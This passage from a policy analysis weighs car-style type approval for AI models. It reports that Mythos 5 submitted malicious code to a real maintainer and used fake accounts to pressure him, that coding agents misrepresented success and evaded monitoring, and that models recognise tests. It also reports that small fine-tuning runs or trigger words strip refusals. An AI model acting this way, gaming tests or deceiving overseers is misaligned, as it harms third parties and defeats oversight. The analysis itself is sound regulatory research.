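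Test results also depend on how much computing the model is allowed to use. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview's performance on its hacking tests was still improving at 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. A tight limit can also hide bad behaviour. In the AISI attack tests, Opus 4.8 reasoned at such length that 153 of its 200 runs reached the model's memory limit early, and Järviniemi and colleagues think it might have attacked more often in longer runs.

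There is little controlled evidence on how much the tester's skill and tools matter. David Slater, co-founder of the AI security company Armadin, told Axios that Armadin's agents had passed every public cybersecurity benchmark within four weeks, with the help of extra training and human expertise (Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026)). Armadin sells this kind of testing, and the example doesn't separate the effect of expertise from that of training. Still, it suggests that specialists can get a much higher score from a model than ordinary testers can.

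The tools used to test AI models are often AI models themselves. AISI used Opus 5 both to simulate the hacking exercises and to classify what the tested models did. If another laboratory used a newer model instead, the results might differ even if the tested model's weights were identical. UN Regulation 94 prevents the equivalent problem in crash tests by specifying what the barrier is made of. An AI rule could similarly specify the version of the simulator, but newer models might then become increasingly able to recognise that simulator.

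### Whether evaluations predict behaviour after release

Direct comparisons of how models behave in tests and in real use are rare. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), the OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. An authority relying on those tests would have judged the models more dangerous than they were, and might have held back an acceptable one.

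The researchers then varied what they told the models about the evaluation. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the correct purpose changed the success rate substantially, and telling them a wrong purpose changed it about as clearly in the opposite direction. The gap between these two conditions was largest in the models that most often misidentified the purpose. For example, a model that mistakes a test of caution for a test of skill might ignore a warning that it would otherwise follow.

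Tests can also overstate how well a system works, as happened with a much simpler kind of AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal checks but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting that a doctor had already acted.

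An authority can measure how often a model misbehaves in real use instead of predicting it. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in around 2%. One agent reported that it had converted a set of software tests, although it had deleted one that it couldn't convert. The sessions came from a public dataset and the research group's own work, so the rates may not hold for other users. An authority can get such figures only after release or from a limited trial.

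### Models that recognise tests

*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reports that Needham and colleagues (2025) found frontier models could tell evaluations from real use better than chance. The earlier work it reviews also shows that recognising a test does not always change a model's behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues (2025) found a compliance gap above 1% in only five of 25 models, and Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that a model's behaviour changed little when it wrote that it was in a test.

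A model can also detect a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applied probes to six open-weight models. Probes are simple statistical classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. Given one test prompt and one prompt from ordinary use, the best probe for each model identified the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

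Anthropic uses similar tools on its own models. In 43% of the transcripts from its automated behaviour checks of Claude Mythos 5.2, it found internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5 was 32%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company says little about how the model's behaviour changed. Without that information, an outsider can't tell whether the safety results are too favourable or too harsh.

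Testers have sometimes given up on reaching a conclusion. One outside organisation that examined a Claude model did not believe it could learn much about the model's alignment, because the model so often recognised that it was being tested (Chicago Policy Review's *AI mishaps are warning signs we can't ignore* (2026)).

More realistic tests help. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) checked that models could not reliably tell the simulated work from real deployment data. They found no sabotage of safety research in three Anthropic models tested this way, but warned that a sophisticated model might sabotage work only when confident of success, and that these tests might not catch it.

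### The UK institute's replay of its July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. In its reasoning, the model described these people as simulated characters.

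AISI wanted to know whether Mythos 5 had simply lacked information. During long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that. To replay the episode, Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code, removed wording that suggested the people were simulated, and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. The replay had no internet access, and another AI system simulated the results of the model's actions. The researchers ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification.

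Even with all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs. Yet when they stopped the task and asked the model about the attack, it usually answered correctly. With about four clarifications in the summary, it said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise.

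Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would cause harm. This gap between answers and conduct was clear in only three of them when they were asked instead whether the maintainer was real. An authority that relied on questioning Mythos 5 would have received mostly reassuring answers, so a test of conduct has to give the model a task.

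The model's arguments that the maintainer was simulated were often poor. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited as evidence a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many programmers keep such a file in their projects. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the setting was artificial. All the clearly invalid arguments favoured continuing the task. The researchers suspect that training had rewarded the model for finishing tasks even when it relied on false conclusions, but they had no access to the training records that could confirm this.

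The researchers then tested eight models in the 100 simulated scenarios. Each scenario began with a summary of earlier failed attempts at a hacking exercise, and they recorded whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | practical obstacles |
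| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | practical obstacles |

The zero results for GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 are weak evidence for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because the attack looked too difficult, so it might have gone further against an easier target. Opus 5.5 stopped for better reasons, but it may have recognised the test. Mythos 5 suggested that it might be in an alignment test, which checks conduct rather than skill, in only 2% of runs. Anthropic's newer models did so far more often and attacked far less. The researchers couldn't say how much of the improvement came from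 better training. Anthropic and AISI disagree about this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. It may have attacked more freely because nobody seemed to be at risk, although the attacks still broke its instructions. But an authority shouldn't excuse such behaviour too readily, because models can also mistake real situations for simulated ones. Mythos 5 attacked a real person while describing that person as simulated, and OpenAI has found models stating that they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic.

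### How this differs from Volkswagen's test detection

An AI model that behaves well only when it detects a test misleads an authority much as Volkswagen's diesels did, because it will behave differently for customers than it did in the approval tests. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to do this, but an AI model could learn to do it without anyone intending it. Models learn from text that includes writing about AI testing, and developers reward good behaviour in training exercises that can closely resemble tests. Either could teach a model to behave differently when it detects signs of a test.

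Some of the remedies used for cars work less well when the developer didn't intend the model to behave differently in tests. Researchers found Volkswagen's stored speed curves by searching its engine software, but a model has no separate piece of code for recognising tests. A developer can't list a feature it doesn't know about, and the European ban on strategies that change a vehicle's performance during testing is aimed at manufacturers that adopt them. An AI authority could require developers to measure how much a model's behaviour changes when its input looks like a test, and refuse approval if the change is large, whatever the cause.

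The direction of the error is also less predictable for AI models than for cars. Volkswagen's software always made the cars look cleaner, whereas the six models in OpenAI's comparison looked worse in tests than in use. An authority therefore can't correct for the error by adding a fixed margin to every result, the way European regulators did for measurement error in road tests.

### Possible substitutes for a specification

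A capability threshold ties a developer's duties to what its model can do. For instance, a model that can break into a company's network without help might need stronger safeguards before release. Tests can already establish that a model has at least a certain ability, because one documented success proves it. They are much worse at establishing that a model lacks an ability, because more computing power or a better tester might have succeeded. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* notes that Li and colleagues (2026) found models more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests, so thresholds may suffer less from evaluation awareness. But two very different models can exceed the same threshold, so although a threshold can determine which rules apply to a model, it can't show whether an altered model is still the approved one.

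A safety case can combine several kinds of evidence. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company treats full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. At present, a safety case can show what a developer is assuming and where it has little evidence. A case for Opus 5.5 might cite its 300 clean runs, and a competent reviewer would ask how many of them the model had recognised as tests. The written case would make it easier to raise that question but would not add any evidence to answer it.

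Inspecting a model's internal workings could provide some of that evidence. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, reports that researchers can alter a model's activity as it runs to strengthen or weaken the internal signals that it recognises a test. If an authority weakened those signals and the model then behaved worse, the authority would have good reason to distrust the original result. This is a little like testing a car without letting it detect the rollers. Inspection can give clues about how a model interprets a situation, but probes still make many mistakes. Nobody can yet read a model's weights and certify that it has no dangerous tendencies, so inspection can't replace tests of behaviour.

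An authority could also test the whole deployed system, including its filters, monitoring and limits on use. Many current tests leave these out on purpose. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that, before OpenAI released the model, AISI switched off its filters against cyberattacks to see what it would attempt without them. That result is useful if the filters fail or someone steals the weights, but it doesn't describe what customers get. An authority would want results with the filters on and off for a hosted model, but should rely on the results without filters for an open-weight model.

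Monitoring needs testing too. After analysing its own incidents, Anthropic concluded that one of its monitors would probably have missed an attack by Mythos 5, because the model's false reasoning made its actions look justified (cited by Järviniemi and colleagues). A system test with planted misbehaviour could measure how often this happens.

Tests of the whole system, combined with figures from a limited release, can establish roughly how often a hosted service fails in specified ways under specified conditions. This is probably the closest of the four substitutes to a car crash test. It can't put a useful upper limit on the rate of very rare disasters, and the developer can make the result out of date by changing a filter the next day.

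## What happens to AI models that are updated or fine-tuned after testing

After a test, the developer can change an AI model by replacing a filter, retraining the weights, rewriting the system prompt, connecting new tools, letting the model reason for longer or moving it to different hardware. Customers and third parties can also fine-tune it. Any of these changes can alter the answers that users get, and several leave the weights unchanged.

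### Six kinds of change

| Change | Example | New weights? | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained or replaced model | An app switches to the developer's newest model | yes | developer |
| Instructions or filters | A coding assistant gets a limit on the length of its answers | no | developer, and customers for their own products |
| Tools | The model gains access to web search | no | developer or customer |
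| Computing time per answer | The default thinking effort falls from high to medium | no | developer or user |
| Serving system | Requests go to a different type of chip | no | developer or cloud company |
| Fine-tuning | A company trains the model on its own documents | yes | customer, or anyone if the weights are open |

An authority could keep a digital fingerprint of the approved weights and compare it with the fingerprint of the weights in use. This would detect retraining or fine-tuning, but not changes to the model's instructions, tools, thinking time or servers.

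### How often developers release models

Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. Earlier that year, Google had released four of its faster, cheaper Flash models in 106 days (Fortune, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, 2026). It had expected to release its flagship at the time, Gemini 3.5 Pro, in June, but still hadn't done so in early September.

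Constantin (2026) reported in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* that Neon also replaced an earlier model, Argon, in the Gemini app. The same app therefore ran different models before and after the switch. If an authority had approved the app by name, its certificate would have provided little information about the model the app was running.

The Dutch authority took eighteen months to review Tesla's driving system, which was unusually long. If Google had kept releasing models at its autumn pace, it would have released over forty in that time. Even if each review took only a month, the authority would have had two or three Google models under review at any moment, in addition to other developers' models.

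The autumn may have been an unusually busy period, and some of these releases were minor upgrades. Neon scored only one point higher than its predecessor, Carbon, on Artificial Analysis' main index. A full review of every such model might be a poor use of testers' time, but two models with similar overall scores can still behave differently.

### Three serving faults at Anthropic in 2025

In August and September 2025, Anthropic's Claude models gave some users worse answers because of faults in the systems that ran them, although the models themselves had not changed. According to McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of chip and tries to make the results equivalent on all of them.

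One fault began on 5 August, when the system started sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for an upcoming version that could handle much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers made this far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more than others. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

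A separate configuration mistake made models occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or write code with obvious errors. The third fault was in a compiler, a program that translates other programs into instructions for a chip. It sometimes caused a shortcut for finding the most likely next words to drop the most likely one. The same request could succeed once and fail the next time, and the fault could appear or disappear when engineers switched on debugging tools. An older workaround had hidden the fault until engineers, believing they had fixed the underlying problem, removed the workaround.

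Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations missed the faults users were complaining about, partly because Claude often recovered from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. One of the faults, the misrouting of requests, lasted about a month. The company's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), credits detailed user reports with helping to find the faults.

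Ordinary test scores are a weak check here, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a model answers 80% of test questions correctly, but only 70% when a request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall score falls by 0.08 percentage points. A tester would need about four million questions per version to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance level. If 16% of requests are misrouted, the score falls by 1.6 points, and about 10,000 questions per version are enough.

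Comparing the probabilities that two systems give to each possible next word is a more sensitive test than marking their answers. If both systems work correctly and run the same weights, those probabilities should be nearly the same. In InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the programmer Mike Hearn criticised the apparent lack of unit tests (small automatic checks of individual parts of a program). Anthropic had mostly promised better evaluations.

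The company also promised to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers. An AI authority would need a similar check for conformity of production. Copies of a weights file are exact, but two customers can still get different service, so the authority would also have to test every route by which customers reach the model. The misrouting never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service, and it affected less than 0.0004% on Google's. An inspector in early August would have needed about 370 separate conversations on Anthropic's own service for a 95% chance of encountering one misrouted request, and at least 750,000 through Google's cloud.

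### New instructions and less thinking time

Anthropic had similar trouble in the spring of 2026, this time after deliberate changes. The company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about Claude Code to three decisions, none of which changed model weights.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default thinking effort from high to medium, because the program sometimes thought for so long that it seemed frozen. On 26 March it tried to make old sessions cheaper to resume by deleting the model's earlier reasoning once. A bug deleted it again at every turn, so the model kept working with less and less record of its reasons. On 16 April the company added an instruction limiting the model to 25 words between actions and 100 in most final answers. It had corrected all three changes by 20 April, for a total of six changes, including the corrections, in under seven weeks.

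The company had tested the length limit for several weeks and found no loss of quality. A broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one test for two models. Human reviewers, automated reviewers and several layers of software tests all missed the memory bug. An unrelated experiment hid it from most staff, who weren't always using the version that customers had.

These changes did not affect customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface, so an inspector who tested the models that way would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic measured a loss of quality, and there is no sign that the changes made the models dangerous. But each change made the product worse at programming, even though its purpose was modest, such as saving time or shortening answers.

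### Abilities gained without retraining

Extra tools, better prompting or more thinking time can also make a model more capable. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues estimated how much extra training would have produced the same gains. More recent studies have tested a single model under different conditions. For example, the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview's hacking performance was still rising after 100 million tokens.

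More thinking doesn't always help, though. At its highest effort setting, Neon scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' index at $6.44 per task. One setting lower, it matched Carbon's score of 60 for less than $3.90. The lower setting scored higher on a test called GDP.pdf, 33.4% against 28.0%. Some of that gap may be chance, but a tester can't assume that the highest effort setting will reveal a model's greatest abilities.

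Tools make the approved product harder to define. A model might fail a biology test because it lacks some knowledge, then pass once a customer connects it to a search engine. If the authority had tested the model without tools, it would have tested a version that few customers use.

### Fine-tuning and refusals in 2023

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the person doing it doesn't intend it to. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small open-weight model from Meta, Llama-2-7b-Chat. They wrote 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use the developers prohibited. Another AI model, GPT-4, rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers calculated the share of answers with the worst rating.

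They fine-tuned the models on ordinary collections of instructions and answers, which developers and researchers widely used to make models more helpful.

| Model | Training data | Worst-rated answers before | Worst-rated answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
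| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (images and text) | 0% | 18.8% |

Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the most affected, so a retest that left out those subjects would have understated the damage.

Deliberate attempts to remove a model's safeguards did far more damage. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8%. Ten other examples that contained nothing openly harmful, and that no screening tool flagged, raised it from zero to 87.3%. A developer that hosts fine-tuning for customers therefore can't rely on screening their data alone and also has to test the fine-tuned model.

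Even that test can fail if the inspector doesn't know which words trigger a model's harmful answers. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a model that gave the worst-rated answers to only 4.2% of the harmful requests, but to 63.3% when the requests included certain extra words.

Both models are long out of date, so the exact rates shouldn't be applied to current ones. Adding refusal examples to the training data reduced the harm but didn't restore the original safeguards.

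### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Qi and colleagues measured whether models would obey harmful requests. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one narrow task made it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

Researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions that weren't about programming. Training on secure code didn't have this effect. The rate of misaligned answers was about 20% on eight questions that the researchers had picked for their interesting results. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that it was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance, which is probably the fairer figure.

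In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. A version of GPT-4o trained only to give wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Training on correct advice in the same fields caused no such behaviour. Subtle mistakes did slightly more harm than absurd ones, which makes harmful training data harder to catch by reading through it.

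Later work found large effects from training on other subjects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models trained on narrow medical, financial and sports data. The models gave misaligned answers to between 27% and 35% of prompts outside those subjects.

Many models do not show the effect consistently. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code and compared them with copies trained on secure code. They trained each model twice, changing only the random seed, a number that controls the chance elements of training. Only two of the 12 became significantly more misaligned both times, and both had more than 200 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. Three others did so in only one run.

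This last result is a problem for type approval because the same model, data and settings produced a significant change in one run and none in the other. A test of one fine-tuned model may therefore not hold for another made the same way, so the authority would have to examine the weights the customer will use.

Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice had a worse effect than fine-tuning on insecure code. It made all 12 models more misaligned, perhaps because the tests also included questions about harm and human safety, which are close to the subject of the training.

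Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained each of eight open-weight models on 13 different datasets, which gave 104 altered models, and tested them for eight kinds of misbehaviour with 3,202 test items. Their measure of change allows for how badly the model behaved to begin with:

change = (new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate)

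Zero means no change, and 1 means the model now misbehaves every time. For example, if a model deceived in 60% of cases before training and 77% afterwards, the change would be about 0.43. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets.

| Model | All behaviours | Deception | Dangerous content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.643 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.275 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.172 |
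| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.083 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.105 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.088 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.032 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 |

Gemma-4-31B looks robust overall, but its deception score rose a great deal after fine-tuning. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed, but this may reflect the training method more than the model. The fine-tuning used a common method that adjusts a small set of added weights, and because of the model's unusual design, it left many components unchanged. Another method might give a different result.

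The figures are also weak because Domingues and colleagues ran each combination only once and used AI models as judges. Ministral lost some of its general ability too, which may account for part of its high score.

The most useful finding for an authority is that short tests can miss changes in a model's behaviour. Among pairs of altered models with identical scores on the original eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of behaviour. Training on insecure code produced an average score of zero on those questions but increased discrimination by 0.18. Training on one set of faulty mathematics answers also produced a score of zero but increased deception by 0.31. A regulator that retested altered models with only those eight questions would have missed both changes.

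### Open weights that resist alteration

An authority can't retest every copy of an open-weight model, so it would help if some properties survived any change to the weights. Most safeguards added after the main training don't survive such changes. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, can consistently undo them.

To keep models from learning about biological threats, O'Brien and colleagues filtered related documents out of the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The strictest filter excluded about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. A more selective version, which used a second program to check the suspicious documents, added less than 1% to the computing needed. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

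The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on about 300 million tokens of biology text. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the earlier safeguards tested. Training on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly weakened one of those safeguards, but didn't increase the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

This is the closest AI has come to having a part that an inspector can check only once. A customer who fine-tunes a model to write advertisements is unlikely to accidentally teach it something it never learned. However, the filtered models could use the missing information when the researchers supplied it in the question, as a search tool might. None of the defences held when the researchers combined this with further training. The whole training attack took about 17 hours on two chips, so a determined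 group could go well beyond 10,000 steps.

The models were also small, and the researchers measured knowledge with test questions rather than practical tasks. A frontier model might work out some of the missing facts. Filtering may help most with specialised knowledge. It is much harder to see how a developer could filter out everything that teaches a model to flatter or deceive.

### Why size and purpose are poor guides

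Vehicle authorities decide what to retest by asking which approved properties a change could affect. Nobody can yet determine this reliably for AI models, so a regulator will be tempted to base retesting on something easier to measure, such as the amount of extra training.

In experiments, the size of a modification did not reliably predict its effect. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, at a cost of 20 cents, removed most of its refusals. Adding one sentence to Claude Code's instructions, with no training, made it worse at programming. A threshold based on computing power, like the one the European Union uses for modified models, would miss both changes. Yet Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed after 13 complete training runs on harmful data.

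The stated purpose of a change isn't a much better guide to which tests are needed. Customers who trained their models on Alpaca would have said, truthfully, that they wanted to make them more helpful. OpenAI had similarly good reasons for each part of the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter its users. A regulator could still learn something from the purpose, since training on deliberately bad advice is clearly riskier than training on good advice. But it can't use the purpose to decide to skip a test, such as one for deception.

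Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict how well it would score on particular questions afterwards. If this works for other kinds of training, testers could eventually focus on the behaviour most likely to change, as car engineers do.

### Harmless changes and automatic retesting

Most of the alarming results come from training data that researchers chose because it was bad. Domingues and colleagues also trained models on good answers to the same prompts, for 12 of their 13 datasets, and found almost no increase in misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues found that data written by people instead of AI models caused broad misbehaviour only in models that had become slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned at the start. Ordinary fine-tuning with careful settings is probably much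 safer than Qi and colleagues' figures suggest, although nobody seems to have measured how often real customers' models misbehave.

Harm from fine-tuning is also often avoidable. Schreiber and Goldstein could have prevented misalignment in five of the seven insecure-code training runs that caused it by stopping early, while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. Early stopping never achieved this for training on the medical advice. Wang and colleagues reversed the effect of insecure code with about 200 harmless examples. But according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Dubiński and colleagues found that three common remedies made misbehaviour rarer but confined it to particular contexts, some of them innocent. An ordinary retest might never include those contexts.

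A regulator can't tell in advance which changes are harmless, so the obvious answer is to run every automatic test on every version. Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of evaluations on each change to Claude Code's instructions. Those evaluations would probably have caught the length limit before release.

Testing every version would also produce many false alarms. If an authority ran 40 independent tests and counted any result with less than a 5% probability of arising by chance as a failure, 87% of unchanged models would fail at least one. Lowering the threshold to 0.1% would reduce this to about 4%, but each test would then need roughly twice as many questions to catch the same faults. Developers that release a model every two weeks would put heavy pressure on the authority to dismiss failed tests as chance results.

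Automatic retesting works best for hosted models, where one company controls the versions and can hold back a change until the results arrive. It works less well for abilities that only specialists testing by hand can find, because they may need more than the two weeks before the next release. For open-weight models, it depends on people submitting their altered copies, and anyone who has deliberately removed the safeguards has a strong reason not to.

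## Government release reviews in China and the United States

China and the United States already review AI models before or around their release. China has done so since 2023 under published rules. The United States began in June 2026, while insisting that developers did not need permission.

### How registration in China became approval

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

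The measures call this a filing, but in practice providers wait for the regulator's decision. Baidu had been admitting users to its chatbot, Ernie Bot, from a waiting list since March 2023, and opened it to everyone on 31 August, when the first group of companies got clearance. A provider applies through the CAC's provincial office and submits its security assessment, list of blocked keywords and test questions. Officials also question the model themselves. Loesel warned American readers about this change from registration to licensing.

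The CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 700 by the end of 2025, an average of more than one a day during 2025. No other release review for AI has handled nearly as many. A company that only connects its product to a registered model can use a simpler procedure at the provincial office, much as a company that converts vans can rely on the chassis's existing approval.

### The Chinese question banks

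The test criteria are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which came into force in November 2025 and incorporates most of a technical document from February 2024. The standard is formally a recommendation, but providers treat meeting it as a requirement for registration.

| What the test measures | Questions in the bank | Questions sampled | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable content | at least 2,000 | at least 1,000 | at least 90% of answers acceptable |
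| Refusing what it should refuse | at least 500 | at least 300 | at least 95% refused |
| Answering what it should answer | at least 500 | at least 300 | no more than 5% refused |

The content questions cover 31 risks in five groups. The first group concerns "core socialist values" and includes subversion of state power, damage to the national image, terrorism and obscenity. The other four cover discrimination, commercial wrongs such as leaking trade secrets, violations of personal rights such as privacy, and inaccurate answers in specialised services. Providers must also keep a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords and may not collect training data from a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful.

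The third test is sensible because it includes questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a provider can't pass by making its model refuse everything sensitive. In the earlier calculation's terms, the test limits false alarms as well as misses.

The refusal test distinguishes reasonably well between models with different refusal rates. With a sample of 300 questions that should be refused, a model that refuses 97% of such questions would pass about 98% of the time, while one that refuses 90% would pass less than once in 500 attempts. But a model can pass while answering 15 of the 300. A regulator might tolerate that rate for political remarks, but a test that allows it would be nearly useless for instructions on making a pathogen, because someone who gets a refusal can rephrase the question and try again.

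Most of this review tests what a model writes. The list of 31 risks has no separate entry for the ability to break into computer networks or for what an agent does unsupervised. The measures also exempt organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in China, so a company could run a very dangerous model internally without registering it.

The standard requires a provider to repeat its own security assessment after an "important" update but sets no numerical threshold for importance, so the decision to reassess is largely left to the provider's judgement. The related rules on algorithm filings give a provider ten working days after a change to correct its entry. Chinese carmakers have less freedom, since they must file a software update before sending it out.

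### The June 2026 order and the withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

In the United States, the sequence of events began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave only a handful of organisations access because it thought existing safeguards were insufficient, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

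The government already had a way to test such models. Under earlier agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements didn't provide for public information about the tests and didn't include every frontier developer.

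On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order told agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking ability, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". It also gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it.

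The order doesn't provide for a decision at the end of those 30 days, or set out what should happen if officials find something alarming. It also concerns only hacking, so dangerous knowledge of biology would not bring a model under the order. Under one clause, nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of partners for defensive work. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access for every foreign national, including those on its own staff. The company couldn't check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models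 off for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. It argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by any frontier developer. It still supported giving the government legal power to block unsafe models through a transparent process based on technical facts.

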